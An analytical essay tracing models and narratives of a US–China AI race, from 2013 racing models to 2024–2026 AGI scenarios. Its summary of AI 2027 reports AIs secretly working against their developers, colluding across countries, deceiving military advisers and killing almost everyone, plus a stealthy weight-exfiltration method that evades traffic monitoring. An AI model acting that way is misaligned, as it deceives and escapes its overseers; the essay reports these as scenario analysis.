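Emery-Xu and colleagues kept most of Armstrong and colleagues' model but changed how a team wins. In the original, the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu and colleagues argued that research involves luck, so a state that is slightly behind may still get there first. They added a number *m* for decisiveness, which measures how much a small lead improves the odds. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins about 55 percent of the time when *m* is 1, about 77 percent when *m* is 6, and almost always when *m* is 50. At very high values of *m*, their results match those of Armstrong and colleagues.

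Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety then greatly improves a state's odds of winning. When capabilities are public, states that find they are far apart compete less, while states that find they are close cut corners on safety. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with two states and an enmity of 0.9, public information is riskier than private only when decisiveness (*m*) is above 6. Below that, knowing the rival's capability makes the race safer. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which published the work as *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, states that the earlier warning about public information holds only when decisiveness is high.

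Someone who accepts the 2013 result might want laboratories to hide their progress, whereas the later result favours openness whenever luck still matters a lot. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development and to rise as people become sure what works. In 1939 and 1940, for example, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing fission research openly. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain, and the Americans put far more money into winning.

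The paper's other historical cases are less convincing. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed Soviet boasts about missiles and thought the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four, which makes this a good example of a race caused by secrecy and bluff. But Emery-Xu and colleagues also use South Africa's hidden nuclear programme as a case of a small gap with a capable leader, although South Africa built only six weapons and was far behind the superpowers. The space race, their example of close rivals with public information, hardly risked a catastrophe that would affect everyone.

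They also dropped the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. If both states run dangerous tests along the way, each state's caution slows only itself but makes both safer. Both then take less care, and the race becomes more dangerous.

Whether a close race is the worst kind depends on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* presents another model from the Centre for the Governance of AI, in which a lagging state holds back a risky technology until it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the general result, a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. A large American lead might therefore not make a bitter race with China safe, because the country that is far behind may be the one that gambles on a risky technology.

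### Models from 2026

More recent models differ mostly on whether self-interest can restrain the racers. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents the contest between two economies as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Each economy's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so whoever pauses for safety loses ground, and both cut safety to the lowest workable level. But a disaster does not reduce security by this measure. The conclusion that both will race follows almost directly from this omission, whereas the teams in the 2013 model do fear a disaster.

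Including the risk of catastrophe in a model can change its conclusion about racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing that risk. If the risk is low, they can go on racing forever, but if it is high enough, racing stops making sense for either of them. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) argues that self-interest could similarly lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. In these models, the decision to race depends on how large the racers believe the risk to be, so a government that thinks it is small will see no reason to stop.

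Hidden progress has also become a central concern. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms struggle to keep to a slower pace when they can hide what their systems can do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that rivals see a company's new capabilities only after a delay, when the company deploys them. Secrecy is dangerous in these models because rivals might use it to break an agreement or understanding, and the 2013 model included neither.

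### Dafoe's research agenda

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, led the Centre for the Governance of AI when he published his research agenda in August 2018, a month before Lee's book. He wanted to attract researchers to a field that barely existed, so the agenda consists mostly of questions. He concentrated on extreme risks because he was writing for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who prioritize them. He said this focus did not necessarily mean he thought such risks were probable.

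Dafoe asks readers to imagine that a leading laboratory sees a breakthrough coming. With a big push, it could develop superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months in fields such as cyber operations, persuasion, or AI research, but nobody knows which abilities will arrive first or how to build them safely. He asks what laboratories and governments would need to have arranged beforehand to avoid "dangerously racing for short-sighted advantage".

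Dafoe defines a technology race by the large gains from being ahead of rivals, which push competitors to give up safety, transparency, accountability and even democracy for a better chance of leading. He cites the 2013 model but questions its lesson that races are more dangerous when the leader's margin is small, pointing to an economic model in which competition is fiercest when the racers are far apart. He also asks how sure a leader can be of its lead, whether closing off its research would preserve that lead, and what difference it makes if a government backs the leader. Other questions concern what could start a race, such as a "Sputnik moment" for the public. Dafoe thought AlphaGo had come closest to one so far, though mostly in China, Japan, South Korea and other places where people esteem Go.

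In the agenda, Dafoe uses the United States and China as likely examples but does not assume that they are the racers. His competitors are "firms and countries", and the company in his opening scenario has no nationality. The factors he lists as possibly important include whether the leader is based in the United States or China, whether scientists run the project, and how open it is. When discussing economics, he asks how much China gains from being able to direct a large economy, collect and share citizens' data, and shut out foreign companies, and what the United States might do to reinforce its lead. He also cites a 2018 warning by Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh that describing AI as a race could itself be harmful.

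One of Dafoe's suggestions is close to the Commission's policy, but for a different reason. He writes that if a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader, it would arguably be better for AI leaders to stop their capabilities from spreading to others. The Commission wanted a two-generation lead in chips to keep America ahead of China, while Dafoe was thinking of the time a safe lead would give the leader to be careful. A lead improves safety only if the leader uses it to be careful and its rivals do not respond by taking more risks.

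His discussion of solutions is mostly about cooperation. He expected countries to start with informal norms, move on to limited treaties and perhaps build institutions later. He thought agreement more likely when the parties fear the consequences of failure, trust each other, agree on what compliance means, can check it quickly, lose little if someone cheats, and gain little by cheating. He thought AI did badly on the last four. He was more hopeful about shared fear, and about trust, because China and the West had "a relatively cooperative relationship compared to other international arms races", though he also mentioned that the Trump administration had begun a trade war that year.

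Dafoe described four possible international bodies, each more powerful than the one before. The first would set safety standards, which he considered feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. The second could also inspect countries and authorize sanctions, roughly as the International Atomic Energy Agency and the World Trade Organization do. The third could enforce the rules itself. The fourth would develop advanced AI on behalf of the world, with a monopoly and largely outside the control of the great powers. Dafoe asked what could persuade those powers to give up so much control, and suggested studying the failure of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control.

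## The early critics of the race description

When Dafoe published his agenda in August 2018, other writers were already arguing that "race" was the wrong word. Some thought AI was not something countries could race for, and others thought China was much weaker than the race description suggested. Some pointed out that American and Chinese researchers were working together, or worried that talk of a race was dangerous whether or not it was accurate. Few denied that the two countries were competing, so much of the dispute was about what "race" implied beyond competition.

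### No single weapon and no finish line

Some of the early talk of an AI arms race came from people who wanted to prevent one. In 2015 AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race would be virtually inevitable. By 2020 Will Roper, who ran purchasing for the US Air Force, was warning against falling behind in a "digital arms race with China".

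Heather Roff objected in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2019 that the phrase "arms race" "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". Paul Scharre (2021) quoted her in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* and argued more specifically that AI is a general-purpose technology, unlike a missile or a tank, and that most of its uses have nothing to do with war.

Scharre took his definition from Michael Wallace, who in 1979 described an arms race as "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays of two or more nations". The growth has to come from the rivalry rather than domestic causes, and the countries must be roughly comparable in strength, with closely connected foreign and defence policies. He thought the United States and China arguably met the conditions about strength and policy, so the remaining question was whether their military spending was growing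 abnormally fast. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent, sometimes 20 to 25.

Bloomberg Government had estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of a budget of over $700 billion. To meet Wallace's test for an arms race, the whole budget would have had to grow by 10 percent, or another $70 billion a year, which is 14 times what the Pentagon spent on AI. By that test, there was no arms race in AI. In a later interview with the podcast host Rodriguez, Scharre put AI at roughly 1 percent of the defence budget and still called the contest an "adoption competition".

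The defence-spending test suits expensive weapons such as battleships. It would miss even an intense contest in cheap software, which would hardly change a defence budget. Scharre also gave no comparable figure for China. He did allow for a different kind of arms race, like the one biologists describe between predators and prey, in which each side keeps adapting to the other and neither gains. Armed forces might compete in this way over speed until people could no longer control the fighting.

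Scharre preferred the term "security dilemma", which the political scientist Robert Jervis used for situations where the steps one state takes to become safer make others less safe. He also accepted that countries might be in a technology race to adopt AI across their economies, and his example of how much that could matter would not reassure someone worried about losing to China. In 1790 China had about a third of the world's manufacturing output and Europe about a quarter. By 1900 Europe had 62 percent and China 6 percent, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land.

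In a July 2019 commentary, The Intercept also complained that "victory remains completely undefined". It was responding to a Politico article that had asked whether America was ceding the future of AI to China, and it asked what exactly the United States was supposed to beat China at. The commentary said that China was using AI to watch and control its own citizens, and that second place in that field "sounds more than fine".

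Crispin Rovere gave the most direct reply in 2020, in The National Interest's *Explained*, where he argued that the AI race is an arms race because whoever wins it will have an advantage in every conflict in the world. His argument does not meet Wallace's test, which is about spending, but it does weaken the point that AI isn't a weapon, since a technology that improves every weapon may matter more than any one of them. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) starts from the critics' premise that AI is a general-purpose technology and concludes that there will be many AI arms races, involving many countries and some violent groups, rather than one between two powers.

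A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, compares AI with the atomic bomb. Which country got the bomb first mattered enormously in the Second World War, but it is much less clear that coming second, third or fourth made a difference in the Cold War. "Race" therefore fits if AI proves to be a more important weapon than nuclear ones and the United States and China are in a struggle for survival.

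Scharre did not address Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage, which would supply the missing finish line. Katja Grace considered very powerful AI in a 2023 Time article and still rejected the comparison to an arms race. In a classic arms race, each side does better by arming, whatever the other does. Grace thought AI might be more like a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where someone who runs may drown along with everyone else. Going slowly can then be the best choice even for a selfish person who expects others to run. Like the models of shared risk, her argument depends on how great people think the danger is.

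### How strong was China?

In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding listed the belief that China was winning the AI arms race as a myth, and built an "AI Potential Index" to test it. For each of four drivers of AI development, he chose measures he could express as a country's share of the world total. He averaged the measures within each driver, then averaged the four drivers with equal weight. A score of 100 would mean one country had all of the world's AI capability.

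| Driver | What Ding measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Share of semiconductor production (2015); funding for makers of chips that users can reconfigure (2017) | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users (2016) | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | Number of AI experts; presentations at AAAI, a leading AI conference (2015) | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial sector | Number of AI companies (2017); investment in them (2012–2016); funding for start-ups (2017) | 25.9 | 41.1 |
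| Index | Average of the four | 17 | 33 |

China led only in data. Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of the Chinese company Baidu, had argued, much as Lee did, that data was the ultimate driver and would outweigh China's other weaknesses. Ding tested this by multiplying the data scores by some factor, dividing all the others by the same factor, and looking for the point where the two countries drew level. He reported that data would have to count for over four times as much as each of the other drivers, though his method gives a little over five times.

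Hardware is probably the weakest part of the index, and it accounts for about two-thirds of the American lead. Half of the hardware score is a country's share of all semiconductor production, most of which had little to do with AI in 2015. Without hardware, the scores would be about 21 and 28, so China would have three-quarters of the American figure instead of half. But Ding had more specific reasons to think China was weak in chips. Four of the ten leading American chipmakers and none of the ten leading Chinese ones specialized in graphics processors, the best chips for training AI. Counting mobile users also leaves out the foreign users whom Lee credited to American companies.

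Ding called the index a first cut and said that the relative sizes mattered more than the exact numbers. Axios' *Chinese AI is half as good as U.S. capability, report says* (2018) was less careful, treating shares of the world's chips, experts and money as a measure of the quality of China's AI. It also quoted Ding's milder conclusion that "some of the rhetoric" about China's advances had been overblown.

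People who worried about China could accept all these figures, because they were mostly talking about a trend, as the Commission later did. Ding also reported fast growth. China's share of AAAI presentations rose from 12 to about 20 percent between 2010 and 2015, and its share of the world's funding for AI start-ups rose from 11 percent in 2016 to the 48 percent that Lee cited for 2017. Even if the index measured the commercial sector by the 2017 funding alone, the United States would still lead by about 32 to 23.

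Public spending was another common worry. The Intercept related that Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military, had told Politico that the city of Tianjin alone planned to spend $16 billion on AI, while the whole US government spent several billion. That compares planned spending in China with actual spending in the US. Ding found that none of the 911 funds through which Chinese governments invested in companies had yet sold a holding successfully, which suggests that the spending didn't always achieve much.

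In June 2023 Ding, Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao updated the argument to cover the language models behind chatbots, in the *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*. They argued that Chinese developers lagged behind American ones, so the United States could regulate AI without losing its lead. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review by He and Heeks of 62 academic publications and various policy documents, cites a later count of 61 notable machine-learning models from the United States and 15 from China. It also quotes a reminder that Americans had overestimated Soviet bombers as well as Soviet missiles.

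By then Ding was putting more weight on diffusion, arguing that a country's inventions are a misleading guide to its growth if it is slow to spread them. When Ding (2023) testified to the Senate intelligence committee that September, he conceded that this argument applied to economic competition and had "less bearing" on the other ways AI could affect national security. A country whose firms are slow to adopt AI could still use it in missiles or cyber attacks.

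### Research on both sides of the Pacific

In their 2018 review of Lee's book, Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding also objected to describing AI as a zero-sum contest, in which one side can gain only what the other loses. They argued that American and Chinese AI research was closely connected, so each country would hurt itself by trying to hurt the other.

Ding had gathered some of the evidence that spring. China was a major market for American AI hardware, and researchers from the two countries wrote papers together. The number of American start-ups that raised money from Chinese investors rose from 19 in 2016 to 31 in 2017, and the number of Chinese start-ups with American backers rose from 5 to 20. China's leading technology companies also had foreign shareholders. The South African company Naspers owned a third of Tencent, and Yahoo owned 15 percent of Alibaba.

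Those who saw AI as a security problem replied that such exchanges also help armed forces. He and Heeks trace this reasoning through the literature. Most advances in AI have both civilian and military uses, and software is harder to keep inside a country than missiles, so a joint paper on image recognition may also improve a weapon. Both countries can gain from working together, but defence ministries care if one gains more than the other.

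Ding himself showed that the links were also uneven. China produced less than 13 percent of the integrated circuits it needed. It kept Facebook and Google out of its market, which left its internet a closed system, and its effort to build a chip industry included state-directed theft of intellectual property. Controls like those the Commission proposed exploit China's dependence, but they also deprive American firms of Chinese customers, which is the harm Zwetsloot and colleagues had in mind.

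Some critics took a middle position. *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (Pascal and Hwang, 2019) was a reply to the presidential candidate Andrew Yang, who had said in a debate that America was losing the AI arms race to China. Pascal and Hwang agreed with Yang and the Commission about China's current state, but thought a "mix of competition and cooperation" would serve American interests better than an arms-race approach. Their position is fairly close to the Commission's own call for "targeted disentanglement", though the Commission used the word "winning" much more often.

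### What the words might do

In November 2017, two weeks after Schmidt's speech in Washington, the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh finished *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), a paper on the dangers of race talk. It distinguishes the harms that can come from race talk, from a real race and from winning one. They jointly won a best-paper award for the paper, and Dafoe later cited it.

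Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of an AI race can do harm even if nobody is racing. People who believe that a rival is about to overtake them have less patience for precautions or dialogue, and by acting on that belief they may start the race they fear. In a real race, competitors would also be tempted to cut corners on safety, as Armstrong and colleagues had modelled, and the risk of conflict between them would grow. Even a careful winner would be dangerous, because one group would then have an overwhelming technology and no one could restrain it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers to find other ways of describing AI that would encourage collaboration.

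Other critics described how talk of a race might affect attitudes to ethics. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a survey of ethical guidelines, notes that people in a race start to regard ethical considerations as "impediments" to remove. Chatham House (2023), the London think tank, saw a subtler risk that governments would keep their ethical principles but treat them as a means of getting ahead.

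Scharre had argued in Foreign Affairs (2019) that the real danger for each country was the perception of a race, rather than falling behind, because that perception would make everyone rush to deploy unsafe systems. His later article supports this with the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, its developers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. This is good evidence that armed forces skip tests when they are in a hurry, but weaker evidence about race talk, because the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline rather than a foreign rival.

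The early critics mostly agreed that talk of a race described something real. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the rhetoric also reflected real shifts in strategy, including China's announced ambitions and the competition between companies for scarce researchers. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* states that a race had long been established in practice. Kania, who questioned the label in Defense One's *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (2018), still saw clear military competition among the United States, China and Russia. Justin Sherman of the think tank New America, another critic of the phrase, wrote that dropping it "doesn't mean AI development itself doesn't matter". If the competition is real, keeping quiet about it also has drawbacks, since a country that doesn't know it is falling behind won't try to catch up.

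In 2018, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had no measurements of the effects of race rhetoric, although CSET later analysed how people used such language. They based their argument on how people tend to behave when they feel threatened. The argument is reasonable, but it does not show how much of the hurry came from the word "race" and how much from what rivals were doing.

Scharre thought the United States should test its systems thoroughly, tell other countries that it was doing so, and avoid claims of an "AI arms race" that might encourage them to take shortcuts. He did not ask it to stop competing, and he praised the Commission for combining its call to compete with a chapter on the dangers of AI in war. He also understood why officials talked as they did, since they were trying to hurry a slow bureaucracy and did not want to call the technology unready. But he warned that a slow bureaucracy can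 still rush the wrong step. The F-35 fighter went into production before its first test flight, and the programme still took 25 years from initial idea to first deployment.

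## Which assumptions the AGI scenarios of 2024–2026 took over

From 2024, several writers described in detail how the United States and China might race to build AGI, usually before 2030. Much of what they wrote resembles Lee's book, the Commission's report, the war novels or the academic models. Resemblance alone is weak evidence of borrowing, because both writers may have drawn on something older, such as the Manhattan Project, arms races and spies of the Second World War and the Cold War. A shared author or adviser is stronger evidence, though people can change their minds between works. A citation or an acknowledgement is the strongest of the three, though it shows only that the writer knew the earlier work.

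### The later works

*2054* (2024), by Ackerman and Stavridis, brings back some of the characters of *2034* 20 years after the war. An American president collapses during a speech and dies, apparently killed from a distance using a breakthrough in AI. The United States slides towards civil war while governments and private groups hunt for the technology. China is only one of the powers in the hunt, and the main conflict is among Americans.

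Aschenbrenner (2024) published the book-length essay *Situational Awareness* two months after OpenAI fired him. He had worked there on controlling AI smarter than people. He argues that the United States is ahead, but that its laboratories barely protect their secrets and China could still win by stealing them and building its own computing centres. He expects the American government to take over AGI development in some form by 2027 or 2028.

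Eric Schmidt, the former chair of the Commission, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that if either the United States or China tried to dominate the world through superintelligence, the other would sabotage the attempt, by cyberattack or even by bombing data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They want both governments to recognize the threat and refrain from such attempts, while competing in other ways.

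*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes, month by month, a race between two invented companies, the American OpenBrain and the Chinese DeepCent. In the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain discovers that its best AI is probably working against it. In one ending, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using that AI. The two countries' AIs later make a secret deal, and in 2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone. In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. The United States regains its lead by pooling its companies' compute, and China's own AI helps bring down its government in 2030.

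The AI company Anthropic has also published two scenarios for 2028. In the bad one, authoritarian governments write the rules for AI and use the best models for repression, a position they reached with American compute. Anthropic argues that America already has a strong position and should stop making it easier for China to catch up. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit if the US government took this advice.

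The table sets out what these works kept, changed or dropped, and how good the evidence is for each link.

| Assumption | Earlier source | What became of it | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only two countries matter | Lee; the Commission | Kept, but compute replaces data as the reason | Likeness |
| China is a close follower directed by its state | The Commission | Altered: Beijing takes charge late and in a hurry | Likeness |
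| A lead is counted in time, and withholding chips lengthens it | The Commission | Altered: months in AI models replace years in chipmaking | Likeness; shared author for one of the works |
| Theft closes gaps | The Commission | Altered: one stolen file replaces years of copying | Likeness; a citation between two later works |
| The first to AGI gains a decisive advantage | Bostrom | Kept, but the winner is now usually a country | Shared adviser |
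| A narrow lead erodes safety | Armstrong and colleagues | Kept, with a government able to win the lead back | Shared adviser |
| Government takes charge of the laboratories | The Commission, in a much milder form | Altered: coordination becomes control | Likeness |
| A technical surprise can start a war | *2034* and *Ghost Fleet* | Altered: fear of a future weapon replaces a secret one | Likeness; shared authors for *2054* |
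| Data decides who leads | Lee | Dropped | None |
| The two countries should learn from each other | Lee | Dropped | None |
| Most ties with China are worth keeping | The Commission | Dropped | None |
| A third power can decide the outcome | *2034* | Dropped, except in *2054* | Shared authors for *2054* |
| The racers have no nationality | The academic models | Dropped | None |

### Two countries, one of them late

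Lee expected the rest of the world to fall far behind the two leaders because companies with more users would collect more data. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, the rest of the world also falls far behind, but because it has too little computing power. By August 2027, American companies have 70 percent of the world's computing power for AI and China has 10 percent, which leaves 20 percent for everyone else.

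In *AI Superpowers*, Lee treated other countries as markets for the United States and China to divide. In *AI 2027*, the governments of those countries can hardly find out what is happening. OpenBrain has promised to share its models with Britain's AI safety institute before deploying them, but it counts only a public release as deployment, so the British government remains uninformed. Russia tries to steal the same model as China and fails because it has not spent enough on spies. European leaders, joined by India and Israel, hold summits to demand a pause, but this has no effect on OpenBrain's work.

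The Commission saw China's government as organizing a national effort, and many Americans read the 2017 AI plan the same way. In *AI 2027* the state is firmly in charge by 2027, but it is improvising. The general secretary distrusts software companies, prefers factories and commits to AI only in mid-2026, when hawks in the Party persuade him. He then makes Chinese companies share their discoveries, merges the best researchers into a group led by DeepCent, and sends over 80 percent of new chips to a guarded zone beside the Tianwan nuclear power station.

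Aschenbrenner is a likelier source for this version than the Commission. According to Transformer, he warned that the Chinese Communist Party would wake up to AGI, and the scenario's chapter about the general secretary is titled "China Wakes Up". The similar wording doesn't prove that Kokotajlo and colleagues borrowed from him, but they had certainly read him, since they link to his essay elsewhere in the scenario.

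Lee himself described Chinese companies as dozens of rivals copying and undercutting one another, which does not fit a story with a single national champion. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin, who has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, argues that Washington makes the same mistake by treating many competing firms as one state project. He concedes that the state can still direct those firms when it thinks vital interests are at stake.

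### Leads, chips and stolen models

The Commission wanted to stay two generations ahead in chips, or roughly four to six years. *AI 2027* describes a lead of months in AI models. DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026, two months behind in August 2027 and three months behind that November. OpenBrain's American rivals start three to nine months behind it.

The two-month lead in the scenario is large because AI speeds up research. An "AI R&D progress multiplier" of 1.5 means that a company improves its algorithms as much in one week with AI's help as it would in a week and a half without it. OpenBrain's multiplier is 10 in June 2027 and 25 in August, when DeepCent reaches 10. During those two months OpenBrain makes between 20 and 50 months' worth of ordinary progress in algorithms, so the real gap between the companies is roughly two to four years. The gap is in algorithms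 rather than chips, but its size is fairly close to what the Commission asked for.

Both works rely on chips to preserve the American lead. The Commission wanted to restrict the machines that make chips, but thought that sweeping limits on general-use chips would hurt American firms. Kokotajlo and colleagues take for granted the limits on AI chips that Washington imposed from 2022. In their scenario, China uses smuggled Taiwanese chips, older chips bought legally, and its own chips, which are about three years behind the best. The White House tightens the rules again in 2027, which they expect to widen the gap.

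Kokotajlo seems to have changed his mind about whether a lack of chips would hold China back. AI 2027 concludes that it would, but in his 2021 story the chip battle barely slows progress in hardware. The two scenarios are certainly linked, since he worked on both, and a note on the AI 2027 website lists chip export controls among the things he got right in the 2021 story.

Schmidt, who helped to write the Commission's report, also co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. Like the Commission, the paper favors making advanced chips in America. It puts more emphasis than the Commission did on keeping chips away from terrorists and rogue states, because chips in their hands would be dangerous no matter who is ahead in the race.

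Transformer describes another personal link, Jason Matheny, who studied existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) at Bostrom's institute before he founded CSET and joined the Commission. Citing a report in *WIRED*, Transformer names him among a few officials who did the key work on the chip controls of October 2022. He could have carried Oxford's ideas about AGI into chip policy before any of the later scenarios appeared, but his career doesn't show which of his reasons for supporting the controls came from Oxford.

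Theft was already a common American worry before 2024. The Commission wanted stricter checks on researchers with links to foreign militaries because it worried about knowledge leaving the country gradually, in people's heads and papers. Aschenbrenner worried about a faster loss. He wrote that the leading laboratories were handing the secrets of AGI to the Chinese Communist Party "on a silver platter". They also needed to protect the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a reader's digest of the essay, says American work on safety would mostly be irrelevant if another country stole an AGI's weights.

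AI 2027 describes in detail how China could steal a model's weights. In February 2027, Chinese agents use an insider's credentials to get into 25 servers running OpenBrain's model Agent-2. They copy 4 percent of the weights from each server, about 100 gigabytes, slowly enough to avoid a suspicious jump in network traffic. Each piece leaves the building in under five minutes, and the whole operation takes less than two hours. An AI that monitors traffic detects the theft too late. The passage about Chinese spies inside OpenBrain links to Aschenbrenner's chapter on security, "Lock Down the Labs", so the worry has a cited source, but the method of theft seems to be original to AI 2027.

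China is still behind after the theft. DeepCent must run Agent-2 on fewer and worse chips, and six months later it is advancing at half OpenBrain's pace. Earlier writers seldom considered that a country could steal an invention and still lack the means to use it. Lee came closest, since he argued that the age of implementation favored countries that could put a known invention to work.

### What the winner gets, and what winning costs

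*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Aschenbrenner's essay, says superintelligence will give whoever has it "a decisive economic and military advantage", and that the survival of the free world is at stake. It illustrates this advantage with the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with newer technology quickly beat a large Iraqi army. Neither Lee nor the Commission had claimed that the first country to reach AGI could dominate the world. Bostrom had described a winner that could, but it was a "project", which might be a company.

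Aschenbrenner's phrase is close to Bostrom's, and *Summary of Situational Awareness* replaces it with Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage". The best evidence for a link is in the acknowledgements, where Aschenbrenner thanks Carl Shulman for formative discussions. Shulman worked at Bostrom's institute and wrote the 2013 racing model with Bostrom and Armstrong. This is evidence of a shared adviser, but the acknowledgements don't record what Aschenbrenner and Shulman discussed. The chapter opens with an older source, Winston Churchill's 1924 essay *Shall We All Commit Suicide?*, which imagined a bomb no bigger than an orange that could destroy a block of buildings. Churchill's essay alone could have led Aschenbrenner to the idea that one invention might decide a war.

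Schmidt's views changed the most. In 2017 he put superintelligence in "the movie department", and in 2021 the Commission he chaired wrote only of "first-mover advantages". By 2025 he and his co-authors were treating superintelligence as a possible route to world domination. Unusually, they concluded that no government should expect to gain this advantage unopposed, because it would be so great that no rival would allow it. Less than two months before their paper appeared, according to Transformer, Wang had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that America must win the AI war.

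American officials in *AI 2027* wonder whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote two endings, and a country gains this advantage in only one of them. In the other, the AIs take it for themselves, and America's lead over China turns out not to matter. Armstrong and colleagues also allowed for a race that doesn't benefit its winner, who can cause a disaster that ruins everyone.

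The scenario's central scene illustrates the 2013 model's main lesson, that a team with a rival close behind takes fewer precautions. OpenBrain's safety researchers ask to stop using Agent-4, the suspect AI, while they investigate. Executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive, that DeepCent is two months behind, and that a pause could give China control of the future. The committee decides to keep using Agent-4, much as the model predicts for a leader with a small margin. The notes to that scene don't mention the model. Elsewhere the scenario links to an interview with Shulman, but for a point about AI managing human workers in factories.

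Aschenbrenner made the same point as advice. One of his section headings, as listed by Aalborg University, is that a healthy lead will be decisive for safety. He reasons that a leader with time to spare can use some of it to get the technology under control. Shulman's help is again the only sign of where he got this idea. Dafoe had suggested the same thing in his 2018 agenda, and it is also a fairly obvious idea.

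*AI 2027* altered the idea by having the leader lose its lead through caution and then regain it. In the slower ending, OpenBrain replaces Agent-4, which speeds up research 70 times, with Safer-1, which speeds it up only 20 times but thinks in English that people can read. OpenBrain loses its whole lead as a result. The president then uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to close the AGI projects of the next five American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 to 50 percent, and within a few months it is ahead again.

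In the 2013 model, a careful team cannot improve its position partway through the race. DeepCent's behaviour is closer to the models. It suspects that its AI is untrustworthy, cannot risk slowing down, and picks a safety method that seems to require few resources but turns out not to work. Emery-Xu and colleagues had described laggards taking such gambles, but the similarity is the only evidence that the scenario drew on their work.

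### Governments and the danger of war

The Commission wanted a White House council to coordinate departments and write a strategy, and it denied wanting a state-directed economy. Aschenbrenner went much further. He thought government control of AI companies was unavoidable because no start-up could handle superintelligence. He called the government-run effort "The Project", an echo of the Manhattan Project. Altman had told American officials in 2017 that China had already begun its own Manhattan Project, so the comparison was in use well before the AGI scenarios were written.

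In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, the American government takes control slowly and somewhat reluctantly. In February 2027 a staff memo gives the president options up to full nationalization, but technology executives tell him that this would kill the goose that lays the golden eggs. He adds security rules to OpenBrain's defence contract instead. After the theft he sends military and intelligence staff to protect the company, and in October, when the public learns about Agent-4, he sets up the committee that holds the vote. The companies lose most of their independence but are never formally nationalized.

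*Superintelligence Strategy* argues against Aschenbrenner's version, warning that China would notice an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence and would probably attack or sabotage it. Schmidt, a co-author, had spent years asking for a larger government role in AI, but here he opposed the largest one then proposed.

The war novels are the obvious forerunners of the fear that a technical surprise could start a war. In *2034*, China uses a secret weapon, and the war grows because the Americans do not understand what hit them. In the later works, a government considers war because it understands what is coming. By August 2027 in *AI 2027*, the White House has asked the Pentagon for a plan to bomb Chinese data centres, and Chinese hawks want to move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes over 80 percent of American AI chips. In the slower ending, China considers going to war if it cannot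 get both countries to slow down, and a note there cites *Superintelligence Strategy*. No similar citation connects either of these two works to the novels.

The two countries do not go to war in either ending, despite the many war plans in the story. The scenario most resembles *2034* in its faster ending. In 2028, OpenBrain's AI convinces American generals that China is building terrible new weapons, the Chinese AI tells Beijing the same about America, and both sides start an enormous military build-up. Pride and poor information mislead the two governments in the novel, whereas in the scenario their own AI advisers deliberately deceive them.

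### What the scenarios left out

The data advantage that Lee saw for China disappears in "AI 2027". Records of what hundreds of millions of Chinese people buy and click don't help teach an AI to do research. In January 2027, OpenBrain makes most of its training data with earlier models and pays people to record themselves doing long tasks. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that these recordings cost about $4 billion a year, for the equivalent of 20,000 full-time workers at $100 an hour. A rich company in any country could buy such recordings, so China's many app users give it no lead.

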